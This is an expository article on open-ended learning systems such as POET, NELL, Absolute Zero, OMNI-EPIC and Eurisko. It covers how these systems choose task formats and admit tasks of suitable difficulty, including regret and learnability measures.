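# Open-ended learning systems: how to build and judge a learner whose set of solved tasks keeps growing

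## How a learner can add to its own tasks: three examples

An open-ended learning system is a program that creates some of its own tasks, learns to do them, and makes further tasks out of the ones it has learned. A task is a job with a measure of success, such as crossing a particular obstacle course or deciding which noun phrases on a web page name cities. The idea comes from natural evolution, which has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years. Since the 1990s, researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, have tried to write programs that also keep producing new things. Later systems apply the idea to simulated robots, fact extraction from web pages, and language models.

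In most other machine learning, people choose one task, collect data for it, and run a program that adjusts a model until its measured performance stops improving. A spam filter, for example, learns to classify emails from examples that people have marked as spam or not spam. Once it is about as accurate as the data allow, further training gains nothing. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) write in *Open-endedness* that "the problem is either solved or not, and the program is finished." Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) describe the same pattern across the whole field in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. Researchers pose a challenge such as image classification or the game of Go, algorithms improve until they beat people at it, and researchers then pose another.

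The alternative is a loop that supplies both:

1. Describe the possible tasks. A person fixes a format for writing tasks down, such as a list of obstacle heights and widths. Everything that the format can express is the task space.
2. Generate a new task from those already solved, by altering one of them or by showing several to a model as examples.
3. Decide whether to admit the new task. The rule for this, the admission test, typically throws out tasks that are malformed, trivial or hopeless.
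4. Solve the task, which requires some means of checking the answer.
5. Store the result, so that step 2 can draw on it next time.

The solved set, meaning the tasks the system has solved so far by its own stated threshold, should then grow for as long as the program runs, but the loop doesn't guarantee this. The format may run out of tasks worth solving, or a faulty check may fill the store with wrong answers. A system has reached a plateau when it keeps running but its solved set stops growing.

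### POET: obstacle courses and walkers

Wang and colleagues built POET at Uber AI Labs around a two-dimensional simulation of a two-legged walker. The walker learns by reinforcement learning, without worked examples or instructions for moving its joints. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings (the environment), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over an attempt. POET's agent is a small neural network with 24 inputs, including ten distance readings and the angles of the joints, and four outputs that drive the hips and knees. Moving forward earns reward, tilting the body or straining the motors reduces it slightly, and a fall subtracts 100 points and ends the attempt. The training method makes 512 slightly randomised copies of the network, runs each one on the course, and shifts the network's parameters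 towards those of the copies that scored well.

The courses change by evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidates, makes randomly altered copies of some of them (mutation) and retains the copies that pass a test (selection). Over many rounds, small changes that help candidates pass the test accumulate. In POET, a course is a short list of numbers for stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and roughness of the ground. The first course is flat. When the walker on a course scores 200 or more, POET may copy that course with a few numbers changed slightly, for example making a gap 0.4 units wider. It keeps the copy if current walkers find it neither too easy nor too hard, favouring copies unlike the courses it already has. Each new course gets its own walker, and the two form an environment-agent pair. Which courses survive depends on the walkers' skill, which in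 turn depends on the courses they have trained on. This mutual adjustment is called coevolution.

The simulator checks whether a course is solved, which requires the walker to reach the far end with a score of at least 230. A course can be the parent of a new one when it is only nearly solved. In the main experiments, POET kept 20 active pairs of courses and walkers and dropped the oldest when new ones came in, so the pairs in memory at any moment are a recent part of the solved set.

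### Stepping stones

At intervals, POET also tests the walker from each course on the other courses. If a walker does better on another course than that course's current walker, POET copies it there. This step is called transfer, and POET includes it because a solution to one task may help with another that looks quite different. A solved task that helps in this way is called a stepping stone.

The best-known example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures from 2008 until around 2016. A small neural network drew each picture. A visitor picked one or more pictures as parents, the site produced mutated offspring, and the visitor picked again. Anyone could publish a result for others to continue from. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts how Kenneth Stanley, one of the platform's creators, was breeding from a picture that resembled an alien face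 when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like wheels. He soon bred a picture of a car from it. A search that scored pictures by their likeness to a car would probably have discarded the face.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) lists the published ancestors of a car in Picbreeder's archive as a face, an eye and a frog, in that order. It also cites earlier work in which evolution failed to reproduce known Picbreeder images when it was aimed directly at them. But gradient descent (a method that follows the slope of the error) does reproduce such images well when someone fixes the network's structure beforehand, so the result doesn't show that every direct search fails. The stepping-stone argument is strongest where nobody knows the right structure or route in advance. Wang and colleagues think this is true of hard obstacle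 courses, and their runs without transfer never solved the hardest class of them.

### NELL: reading the web into a knowledge base

Unlike a learner on obstacle courses, NELL (the Never-Ending Language Learner) had no simulator to check its answers, because it was learning statements about the world. The program began running at Carnegie Mellon University in January 2010. According to *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018), it started with hundreds of categories (such as sport, city and athlete) and of relations between them (such as which athlete plays which sport), about a dozen labelled examples of each, and some 500 million web pages. Its task was to extract statements from the pages into a knowledge base, which stored each belief with a degree of confidence, and to get better at extracting them.

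A dozen examples are too few to train an ordinary classifier, so NELL relied on self-training. The system learns what it can from the labelled examples, applies that to unlabelled text, adds its most confident answers to the training set as if a person had supplied them, and trains again. These added answers are called self-made labels. Suppose that Pittsburgh is among the examples and often follows the words "mayor of". Other phrases that follow "mayor of" become candidate cities, and the contexts where those phrases occur provide further clues. The method's weakness is that the system trains on wrong labels just as it does on right ones. The resulting build-up of errors is called drift.

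NELL guarded against errors by checking whether its own parts agreed. To decide whether a noun phrase named a city, for example, one classifier used its spelling, another used the words around it, and another used the layout of pages that listed it beside known cities. These classifiers were supposed to agree. Other rules linked different categories, such as the rule that nothing is both a beverage and an emotion. Mitchell and colleagues call such rules coupling constraints, and NELL mostly treated them as soft, with a penalty for each violation. Project members and visitors to NELL's website also flagged wrong beliefs.

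People set most of NELL's tasks, but it could add some itself. One component searched the text for relations that often hold between two existing categories. For example, it proposed a relation for side effects from sentences linking drugs and diseases. A trained classifier and a manual filter screened every proposal. By the 2018 account, this process had added 62 relations, and each gave NELL new tasks of learning to recognise it.

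### The never-ending learning problem

From this work Mitchell and colleagues drew a general definition. A never-ending learning problem is an ordered pair

𝓛 = (L, C), with L = {⟨Tᵢ, Pᵢ, Eᵢ⟩} and C = {⟨φₖ, Vₖ⟩}.

L is the set of learning tasks. In each triple, Tᵢ is the performance task, which specifies the set of inputs Xᵢ and the set of outputs Yᵢ of the function to be learned. Pᵢ is the performance metric, which scores any candidate function; the ideal solution is the function from Xᵢ to Yᵢ with the best score. Eᵢ is the type of experience from which to learn. A task in the sense used so far is Tᵢ together with Pᵢ. C is the set of coupling constraints. Each φₖ is a real-valued function that measures how well the solutions to two or more learning tasks fit together, and Vₖ lists those tasks. The learner outputs a sequence of solutions to all the learning tasks, and both the individual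 scores and the satisfaction of the constraints should improve over time.

For NELL's city classifier, Xᵢ is the set of noun phrases, Yᵢ is yes or no, Pᵢ is accuracy, and Eᵢ combines the labelled examples, NELL's current beliefs and a large amount of unlabelled text. NELL's full learning problem had more than 4,100 learning tasks and over a million constraints. Mitchell and colleagues also give the example of a mobile robot with two learning tasks, choosing actions that reach a goal quickly and predicting the result of any action. The constraint is that the chosen actions must reach the goal according to the predictions, so better predictions help train the robot to choose actions.

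This definition fixes the number of learning tasks. The number can grow only if the learner can add tasks and constraints itself, an ability Mitchell and colleagues want it to have so that it avoids plateaus. The definition doesn't specify where the additions come from, whereas in POET the mutation step produces new tasks. POET has nothing corresponding to C, however. Each course has its own score, and no rule connects one walker's performance on a course with another walker's performance on a different course.

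### Proposer and solver

Language-model self-play again uses an outside check, but it creates new tasks differently. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single language model, a neural network trained to predict text, as both a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which answers them. The proposer receives several earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different, then produces a short Python program and an input. The Python interpreter runs the program. If the program finishes without error, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output on two runs, the program, input and output together become a valid task.

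The solver sees part of this triple and has to supply the rest, by predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, or writing a program that fits a set of input-output examples. Python checks these answers as well. The solver earns a reward for a correct answer, and the proposer earns one for tasks that the solver gets right sometimes but not always. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both. Zhao and colleagues started the loop with one trivial program, which returns its input. They describe the method as using zero data, meaning no curated problems or answers, though the model had already learned from a large body of text and code.

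Valid tasks go into the memory whether or not the solver can do them, so the memory's length is a poor measure of how many tasks the learner can solve. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two controls in such a loop, the gate that decides which proposed tasks enter the training pool and the reward for answers to tasks already in it. In its Python experiments, removing the gate reduced accuracy to nearly zero under every reward tested.

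An interpreter checks short, repeatable programs as strictly as a physics simulator checks walking, but both limit what a learner can discover. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, described this limit in *EURISKO* (1983). A discovery program needs some way to carry out experiments, he wrote, and a simulator will do, but the program cannot then go beyond the knowledge built into the simulator. With a simulator of Newtonian physics, it might arrive at Newton's laws or Lagrange's version of them, but never at Einstein's.

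### AM and Eurisko

Lenat was writing from experience with two programs that made new concepts out of old ones. The earlier, AM, appeared in 1976 and worked in elementary mathematics. It stored each concept as a small Lisp program that tested whether something was an instance of the concept. The test for "set of sets", for example, checked that the thing was a set and that all its members were sets. AM altered and combined these tests. Replacing "set" with "list" in that test gives "list of lists", a sensible concept that AM could then look for examples of and make conjectures about. AM used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose promising changes and to rate how interesting the results were. It then altered and combined the better concepts in the next round.

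AM eventually reached arithmetic, but Lenat gave this little weight because the program had started with the notion of a multiset (a set that allows repeats), the natural way to represent the numbers fed to an arithmetic operation. After that, AM made less and less progress. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase remarks that the generation of automated super-mathematicians that AM had seemed to promise never appeared. Lenat and Brown recall in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that the problem was first diagnosed as AM's inability to find new heuristics for the new fields it uncovered. The obvious remedy seemed to be to treat heuristics as one more field to explore.

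This was Eurisko, and for years it went badly. Lenat came to think that AM had worked because useful mathematical concepts have short Lisp definitions, so a small random change to one has a fair chance of giving another useful concept. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, a smaller proportion of changes produced anything useful. Heuristics were harder to change usefully from the start, since some had conditions or actions more than a page long. Lenat then broke each heuristic into many small labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and useful new heuristics began to appear.

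It is hard to tell how far Eurisko could have gone. Mitchell and colleagues write that Lenat never let the system run for a sustained period because he had determined that it would soon reach a plateau. Lenat is more hopeful in his own 1983 account, where he reports searches of over a thousand hours of computing time on designing fleets for a war game and about ten times that on circuit design. He adds that for Eurisko to keep going, its vocabulary of labelled parts also had to keep growing, by about one new kind of part for every seven heuristics it found.

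## Choosing the space of possible tasks

Like Eurisko, which depended on its vocabulary, any system that makes its own tasks can invent only those its task format can describe. POET can keep widening a gap, but it can never produce a door, because none of the numbers it uses to describe a task represents one. Builders have tried formats as small as five numbers and as large as a whole programming language.

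### Five numbers

In POET's original format, Wang and colleagues describe a course by five settings, which they call genes. A setting has no effect until a mutation first picks it and gives it an initial value. Each later mutation of that setting raises or lowers its value by one step, up to a maximum.

| Setting | Initial value | Mutation step | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
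| Gap width | 0.0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| Step height | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness of the ground | random, 0 to 0.6 | random, 0 to 0.6 | 10.0 |

Stump height, gap width and step height are ranges because a course can contain many obstacles of each type. The simulator draws each obstacle's size at random from the range for its type. POET stores the random seed (the number that starts the random draws) with the settings, so it can rebuild the same course later.

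This format is easy to search. Changing a few numbers takes almost no computing, and POET makes up to 512 candidate courses at a time before it tests any. Every candidate is a valid course. A small change in the numbers usually gives a slightly different course, so a walker that can cross the original has a fair chance of learning to cross the new one. The measure of success also stays the same for every course.

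The settings other than roughness combine in about 390 million ways. Each end of the gap range can take 26 values between 0 and 10, which gives 351 possible ranges. Stump height and step height also have 351 each, and there can be up to nine steps. But all of these courses consist of stumps, gaps, stairs and bumps, and many are probably impassable. The format allows gaps of 10, and Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) class a gap of 6 as challenging in *Enhanced POET*, a sequel to the first system. They attribute the plateau that the original POET reached after about 20,000 rounds of training to this format.

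### A network that draws the ground

Enhanced POET replaces the five numbers with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that maps a position to a value. Picbreeder used the same kind of network to generate its pictures. For an obstacle course, the network takes the horizontal position x and outputs the height of the ground there, so running it for every x along the course gives the whole landscape.

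The network starts with one input connected directly to one output. In the simplest case its output is

h(x) = w·x + b,

where w and b are adjustable numbers, so the ground is flat or sloping. Each unit in the network applies one of five functions to its input: identity (no change), sine, sigmoid, square or hyperbolic tangent. Suppose that a mutation inserts a unit with the sine function between input and output. The height becomes

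h(x) = w₂·sin(w₁·x + b₁) + b₂,

and the ground is now a row of even hills. A further unit could make the hills grow taller along the course or flatten some of them. Mutation adds a unit with a probability of 10% and deletes one with a probability of 7.5%. Far more often it only shifts the existing numbers a little. The method, called NEAT, thus changes both the network's structure and its numbers, and landscapes tend to become more intricate as the network grows.

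Wang and colleagues argue that the network can in theory express any landscape at any resolution, because it can grow without a set limit. In their runs it produced jagged slopes, drops and fine irregularities that the original settings could not describe. Using the network also meant that the designers could no longer compare two courses by comparing five numbers, so they needed a new way to measure novelty, based on how well different walkers do on each course. A run of 60,000 iterations with 40 active courses, including training the walkers, took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The original experiments used 256 cores.

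The new format gives one ground height for each position, so it can't include overhangs, ceilings or moving platforms. It also doesn't change the measure of success, so every task is still to walk to the right. Wang and colleagues accept that even with these networks, the system will eventually run out of new courses that the walker could physically cross, though their runs were still finding new ones when they stopped. They changed the transfer rule and the novelty measure at the same time as the format, so the comparison with the original POET doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the format.

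### Categories and relations

A list of categories and relations defines NELL's tasks. For each category, NELL judges whether a noun phrase belongs to it. For each relation, NELL judges whether it holds between two noun phrases of stated categories, such as whether a given city is in a given country. An early version had 123 categories and 55 relations, and the version described in 2018 had 293 and 461.

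A list like this runs out one entry at a time. Mitchell and colleagues report that NELL had found most of the world's country names within its first few hundred iterations, which left little more to learn in that category. The knowledge base kept growing partly because the list grew. Most earlier methods for extracting relations from text needed people to define the relations first. *Discovering Relations between Noun Categories* (Mohamed, Hruschka and Mitchell, 2011) proposed finding them automatically from a large body of text and a list of noun categories. The paper's program, OntExt, became the component of NELL that proposes relations.

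OntExt considers every pair of categories. With 293 categories there are 43,071 pairs, counting each category paired with itself. For each pair, it works in three steps:

1. It collects sentences that mention a known member of both categories. For drugs and diseases, one such sentence is "Prozac may cause migraines", provided that NELL already believes that Prozac is a drug and migraines are a disease.
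2. It takes the words that link the two members, such as "may cause", and builds a table of how often different linking phrases occur with the same pairs. It then groups phrases that behave alike. Each group is a candidate relation.
3. The classifier and the manual filter then screen the candidates.

The 62 relations that remained include which animals eat which food, which award an athlete won, and which clothing goes with which other clothing. NELL later found thousands of examples of the last one, such as a tuxedo jacket and a tie. Others are ones that few people would have thought to ask for, such as beverages made from beverages. The method can only relate NELL's existing categories, not add new ones. The 62 relations equal about 13% of the 461 that NELL had by 2018.

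Each new relation gives NELL five new learning tasks. For the relation between a drug and its side effects, NELL has to learn four classifiers. One judges a pair of noun phrases by the text between them in stored pages, and the others use the results of live web searches, the layout of web pages, and numerical representations of the words. The fifth task is to learn rules that infer side effects from other beliefs. The new relation can then also appear in rules about other relations.

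This multiplication became a problem when VerbKB provided a more productive source of relations. VerbKB starts from the verbs in 500 million web pages, on the reasoning that English usually expresses relations with verbs. It records which categories of noun appear as the subject and object of each verb, and groups verbs with similar patterns. For example, it groups "have", "suffer", "survive" and "endure" when the subject is a person and the object is a disease, which suggests a relation between people and the diseases they have. VerbKB grouped 65,000 verbs, covering 98% of all verb uses in its text, and proposed 86,000 groups as new relations. At five tasks each, these would create 430,000 learning tasks, about a hundred times as many as NELL had. Mitchell and colleagues write that this number raised scaling issues for NELL's hardware and software. They were considering whether to let NELL's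 Twitter followers pick the relations most worth learning.

NELL could therefore easily invent tasks long before it had the resources to learn them. It also had no reliable way to measure success on the new tasks, since no simulator could show, for example, which side effects a drug has.

### Maps and programs written by language models

A language model can write tasks in any notation it has learned. *LLM-POET* (Aki, Ikeda and colleagues, 2024) keeps POET's loop but has a language model write the terrain as a plain-text map. Each character stands for one block, with H for a rigid block, S for a soft one and a dash for empty space. The agents are simulated soft robots, scored by the distance they travel. The team made example maps by hand, wrote a caption for each, and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on the pairs. The model could then turn a request such as "environment with many holes" into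 a map. It could also draw pyramids and spikes, although neither word occurs in the captions. To alter a course, the system either repeats the request and relies on the model's randomness to vary the map, or has a model rewrite the request first. Some maps had the wrong size or contained meaningless characters, and software had to repair them.

Aki and colleagues compared this format with pattern-producing networks while keeping the rest of the system the same. Over 100 rounds, the language model produced 97 courses and the networks produced 95. For each course, the team trained five fresh robots on that course alone and measured how far POET's robot beat the best of them. The average lead was 1.11 with the language model and 0.83 with the networks, which they report as a 34% improvement. But the spread was 0.42 on both figures, and they call the uncertainty high. A larger lead could also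 mean only that the courses were harder for a robot to learn from scratch. The comparison is cleaner than the one in *Enhanced POET*, but it doesn't settle which format is better.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write the entire task as a Python program. Because Python can express any computation, a system that writes it could in principle create any learning environment that a computer can simulate. Faldor and colleagues call this property Darwin completeness. They acknowledge that their own system is not yet Darwin complete, because they restricted it to programs for one physics simulator, PyBullet.

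OMNI-EPIC begins with three tasks described in English. To make a new one, a language model reads several similar past tasks, including some that the robot failed to learn, and describes another, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. The model then writes the code for it. One function sets up the bridge and puts the robot at its start. Others move the segments, give reward for progress, and end the attempt if the robot falls. If the code fails to compile, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times. Another model call discards tasks that seem uninteresting next to earlier ones. Reinforcement learning then trains a simulated R2D2 robot that can move, turn and jump.

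The model also writes a separate function that checks whether the robot has succeeded. The reward has to guide learning from moment to moment, so for "run forward" it might increase with speed and a steadier gait. The success function only needs to test whether the robot has passed a certain point. This is a large change from POET, where every task shares one definition of success. In OMNI-EPIC, a new task can have its own definition, which may be wrong.

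Faldor and colleagues first let the system run for 200 iterations without training any robots, treating every task as solved. Starting from three tasks with no moving objects, the system invented tasks with moving platforms, levers, ball games and deliveries. This run shows the range of the language model's ideas, but not what a robot could learn. They also did five shorter runs with training. In the one they show in detail, robots learned 16 tasks and failed at 6. Fifty people judged whether robots had done what their tasks described, and agreed with the success functions only 72.7% of the time, so some tasks in the solved set are probably not solved.

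*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) gives the language model less freedom. The system invents practice levels to train one agent to play the full game of Craftax, a survival game where players gather materials, make tools, fight monsters and descend through underground floors. An open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, writes each level as a Python program that fills in a template. The model can place any block or creature, choose the player's equipment, and change rules such as how much damage monsters do. It picks the goal from the game's 67 achievements. One starting level, written by hand, gives the player a wooden pickaxe and sword, places five blocks of coal between four and eight tiles away, and sets collecting coal as the goal.

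The template contains the success check, so the model doesn't write one. The check looks up whether the player has earned every achievement on the level's list, and the game engine records achievements. But Craftax also gives rewards for many easy things, such as eating, and without a further incentive the agent collected those rewards and ignored the level's goal. The system then couldn't tell whether a level was too hard or the agent was ignoring it. Mitsides and colleagues solved this with a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average return in the full game.

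After two billion steps of training, the agent's average return on unseen game worlds was 48.55, against 41.59 for the best competing method. It made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15%, and defeated gnome warriors in 15% of games, which the competing methods never did. When the researchers let the model choose goals but not change the world, the return fell to 42.82. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the model write levels that gave the player some of the equipment, or weakened the monsters, until a skill was within reach. The model also needed to see the agent's results. When it wrote levels without them, the return was 41.12, about the same as with ordinary training.

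Tasks written as code also take much more computing time than tasks written as lists of numbers. About 60% of the programs in this system ran without error, so it asked for 12 levels whenever it needed 10, and still filled only about 71% of the places. A full run took 32 hours, while ordinary training on the same hardware took 9. Compiling the constantly changing game code took 14.4 hours. Waiting for the language model took only 1.9, because it wrote levels while training continued. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) continues the work on code as a task format, using an evolving coding agent to generate environments for training agents that have a simulated body.

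### Expressiveness against waste

A richer format contains more good tasks but far more useless ones. Faldor and colleagues give the example of kicking a ball into a goal from endless slightly different positions. Each version is a new program and a task that a robot could learn, but almost none is worth the training time. AM had the same problem as its definitions grew longer. Random mutation works on POET's five numbers because nearly every result is at least a sensible course. Randomly mutating Python code would rarely produce a working program, so code became a practical format only once language models could write it.

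In principle, OMNI-EPIC can reach every program that its simulator can run, but in practice its language model limits it to the programs that model is likely to write. Faldor and colleagues can't rule out that its tasks resemble ones in the model's training data, though they searched online and didn't find the same environments. The model's ability matters too. When Mitsides and colleagues replaced Qwen3-235B with versions of 80 and 30 billion parameters, the agent's return fell from 48.55 to 45.88 and 44.38, respectively.

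A builder also has to decide where the measure of success will come from, and this can matter more than the number of tasks the format can express. POET has one trustworthy check, so it can pose only one kind of challenge. The proposer in *Absolute Zero* can write many kinds of program, but only ones that the Python interpreter can check. OMNI-EPIC accepts almost any task that fits its simulator, at the risk that the check is wrong. The Craftax system falls between these, with widely varied levels that all reuse a check the game already supplies. Where such a simulator exists, this looks like the safest choice, because a wrong check leads the system to build later tasks on ones it only appears to have solved. The drawbacks are that someone must write the template for each new domain and that, as Mitsides and colleagues say of their system, the model can rearrange the world but can't invent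 new mechanics for it.

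## Admitting tasks of the right difficulty

Even with a reliable check, a learner can spend most of its training on tasks that teach it nothing. Training works by comparing better attempts with worse ones, as when POET shifts a walker towards the best of its altered copies. If a task rewards only complete success, there is nothing to compare when the solver always fails or always succeeds. Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026) point out in *DéjàQ* that tasks this hard or this easy also add noise to the training updates.

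A task can be too hard to learn even when it gives partial credit. Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on three difficult courses that POET had generated, five times on each. Some attempts scored better than others, but because a walker loses 100 points for falling, the walkers learned to approach the first serious obstacle and stand still. Their best scores on the three courses were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, well below the 230 needed to solve a course.

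An admission test has to reject tasks that are too easy or too hard. It also has to change as the solver improves, since a gap that no walker can jump early in a run may be easy later on.

### Minimal criterion coevolution

Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, evolved a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that steer through them. A network can reproduce if it solves at least one current maze, and a maze can reproduce if at least one current network solves it. The method doesn't reward speed or measure novelty. Brant and Stanley took the idea from nature, where a lineage continues if its members survive long enough to reproduce. In a single run, the mazes grew more complex and the networks kept solving them.

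Under this rule an impossible maze dies out, but a trivial one can survive indefinitely. According to *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), Stanley addressed this by limiting resources so that the networks couldn't all use the easiest maze. More varied and difficult mazes then evolved.

Wang and colleagues describe another fault of the rule in their account of POET. Suppose some network solves a maze with two dead ends, and a mutation adds a third that defeats every current network. The rule discards the new maze at once, even if one of the networks could have learned to solve it with a little practice. The networks change only by mutation and never practise on a maze, so a harder maze can enter only if some network already happens to solve it. There is also no pressure on a network to get better at a maze it has solved.

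*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) applies the same rule to language models made by merging other models. It discards any task no model in the population can solve, so it too can lose tasks that are only slightly too hard. Another filter discards models that write gibberish, because random characters sometimes match a correct answer.

Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, varied how demanding such a rule is. In their simulated world, a coloured creature reproduces only if it travels to ground that matches its own colours and settles there. They required a match of 95%, 87.5% or 75%, or dropped the requirement, and each run lasted 350,000 reproductions. They measured variety by sorting body colours into 216 bins. With the strictest setting, the creatures filled an average of 51 bins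 over a run and the world barely changed. They filled about 179 with the middle setting and all 216 with the most lenient.

The runs with no requirement also filled every bin, but all ten stagnated. Because every creature reproduced regardless of what it did, the population gradually lost the ability to settle. The share of creatures that settled successfully fell to zero, while it roughly doubled in the other runs. Anyone who logged only the variety of colours would have missed this and ranked the setting among the best. The experiment used creatures, not tasks, so it doesn't show what threshold a builder should use, but it's good evidence that having no criterion can be as bad as having one that is too strict.

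### POET's admission test

POET keeps the minimal criterion but no longer requires that some solver already succeeds. It asks only for a partial score, and leaves the rest to training. Wang and colleagues give the procedure in these steps:

1. Find the parents. A course can have offspring if its own walker scores at least 200 on it.
2. Make the children. POET picks parents at random from the eligible ones and mutates them until it has 512 children. Each child course starts with a copy of its parent's walker.
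3. Check the difficulty. The copied walker tries the child course, and POET keeps the course if the score is between 50 and 300.
4. Rank the remaining courses by novelty, here the distance between a course's settings and those of the most similar courses so far.
5. Go down the ranking and look for a better walker for each course. POET tries every active walker on it, both as it is and after one step of training there, and keeps the best. It then checks again that the score is between 50 and 300.
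6. Admit the courses that pass, up to a limit for each round. If there are now too many active courses, remove the oldest, along with their walkers.

Suppose that there are five children and room to admit only one. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Child course | Score of parent's walker | Novelty rank | Score of best walker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | not ranked | not tested | rejected, too hard |
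| B | 75 | 3 | not tested | left out, no room |
| C | 180 | 1 | 305 | rejected, too easy |
| D | 220 | 2 | 240 | admitted |
| E | 310 | not ranked | not tested | rejected, too easy |

Course C looked promising until a walker from another course crossed it easily. The second check is meant to catch such cases. POET tries the parent's walker along with others and keeps the best, so a course's score should rarely be lower in the second check than in the first. In practice, the second check enforces only the upper limit.

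Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about the order in which courses enter. In their general description, they admit the most novel courses first, but in their description of the experiments, they admit courses with lower scores first. Under the second rule, B would have won the place. The step-by-step algorithm in their supplement resolves the inconsistency, because it sorts the courses by novelty just before the admission loop and never sorts them by score. Admitting low scores first would favour the hardest courses that the limits allow, whereas ranking by novelty favours courses of different kinds.

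The lower limit of 50 is sensible. A walker that falls must first earn about 150 points to reach it, and none of the walkers that learned to stand still would have done so. The upper limit is looser. A course can enter with a score of up to 300, but a walker solves it at 230, so some courses are already solved when they enter. A builder who counts solved courses should also record each course's score at entry, so that courses that took no learning can be left out of the count.

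POET's runs support the decision to admit unsolved courses. Counting from a course's creation, walkers needed an average of 638 rounds of training to solve it in the easiest of Wang and colleagues' three difficulty classes, 1,180 in the middle class and 2,178 in the hardest. Brant and Stanley's rule would probably have deleted most of these courses as soon as they were created. The drawback of POET's rule is that someone has to choose the values 50, 200 and 300 by hand, and they apply only to this way of scoring a walk.

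### Estimated regret

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) criticise POET for testing many courses and then discarding them by a hand-set threshold. They wanted a task generator that adjusts difficulty by itself. Rewarding the generator whenever the solver fails doesn't work, because in a maze the generator soon learns to wall off the goal. Placing walls at random seldom produces a real maze.

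Their method, PAIRED, trains two solvers on every maze. The protagonist is the solver that they want to improve, and the antagonist is on the generator's side. The generator's reward is an estimate of regret, the amount by which a solver falls short of the best possible result:

regret ≈ (best return of the antagonist) − (average return of the protagonist),

where the return is the total reward from one attempt, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Suppose that reaching the goal pays about 1. If the generator walls off the goal, both solvers get 0 and the regret is 0. In an empty room both get 1, and the regret is again 0. If the antagonist gets through at least once and the protagonist succeeds in a quarter of its attempts, the regret is 0.75. The generator therefore earns most from mazes that are possible but that the protagonist usually fails. As the protagonist masters those,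 the reward from them disappears and the generator has to build something harder.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that a solver that minimises its exact worst-case regret will succeed in every task where success is possible, provided that success and failure are clearly separate and a single way of acting succeeds in all of those tasks. Training on random or worst-case tasks gives no such guarantee. But the proof assumes that the solver reaches the minimum, and PAIRED only estimates regret, using the antagonist's result in place of the best possible one. A maze that neither solver can handle yet has an estimated regret of 0, just like a walled-off one, so PAIRED can also overlook a task that is slightly out of reach.

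Later methods dropped the antagonist. Prioritised Level Replay scores randomly generated levels with a single solver, stores those with high scores and trains on them again. ACCEL also mutates the stored levels, much as POET does. Prioritised Level Replay and ACCEL estimate regret from the solver's own records, usually in one of two ways. One subtracts the return the solver now predicts on a level from the highest return it has achieved there. The other averages the solver's prediction errors, counting only the moments when the return was higher than predicted.

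*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these estimates pick out useful levels. It collected 2,500 levels on which a trained robot-navigation solver's success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, then compared the estimates with the solver's results. The first estimate did not correlate with how much the solver could still learn from a level, and correlated slightly with how often it already succeeded. The second did a little better, but it was so noisy that it ranked mastered levels alongside useful ones. Methods that relied on these estimates spent much of their training on levels the solver could already solve. In the version with several robots, these methods did no better than training on random levels.

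Regret performed well in settings simple enough to compute it exactly, so the problem was the estimates, not the use of regret. Both estimates depend on a robot's predictions of its own returns, and Rutherford and colleagues suspect that these predictions are poor when the robot sees only a small part of its surroundings.

### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues recommend a measure that needs no predictions. If a solver succeeds on a task with probability p, its learnability is

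p(1 − p).

One justification for scoring a task by p(1 − p), where p is the learner's probability of success, is that it multiplies the chance of a successful attempt to learn from by the room left for improvement. The product is also the variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it is high when results vary between attempts. Earlier work had derived the same formula for two simple learning settings, where choosing the task with the highest value gives the greatest expected improvement at each step.

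Another common rule rewards a proposer more for harder tasks. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives the reward used in *Absolute Zero* as 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, and the proposer receives it only if the solver succeeds in some attempts but not all.

| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | Difficulty reward 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no reward |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
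| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | no reward |

The two rules differ most on tasks that the solver almost never gets right. The difficulty reward is highest for these tasks, so a single lucky guess among many attempts can raise it from 0 to nearly the maximum. Learnability falls smoothly to 0 as the solver's success rate approaches 0 or 1.

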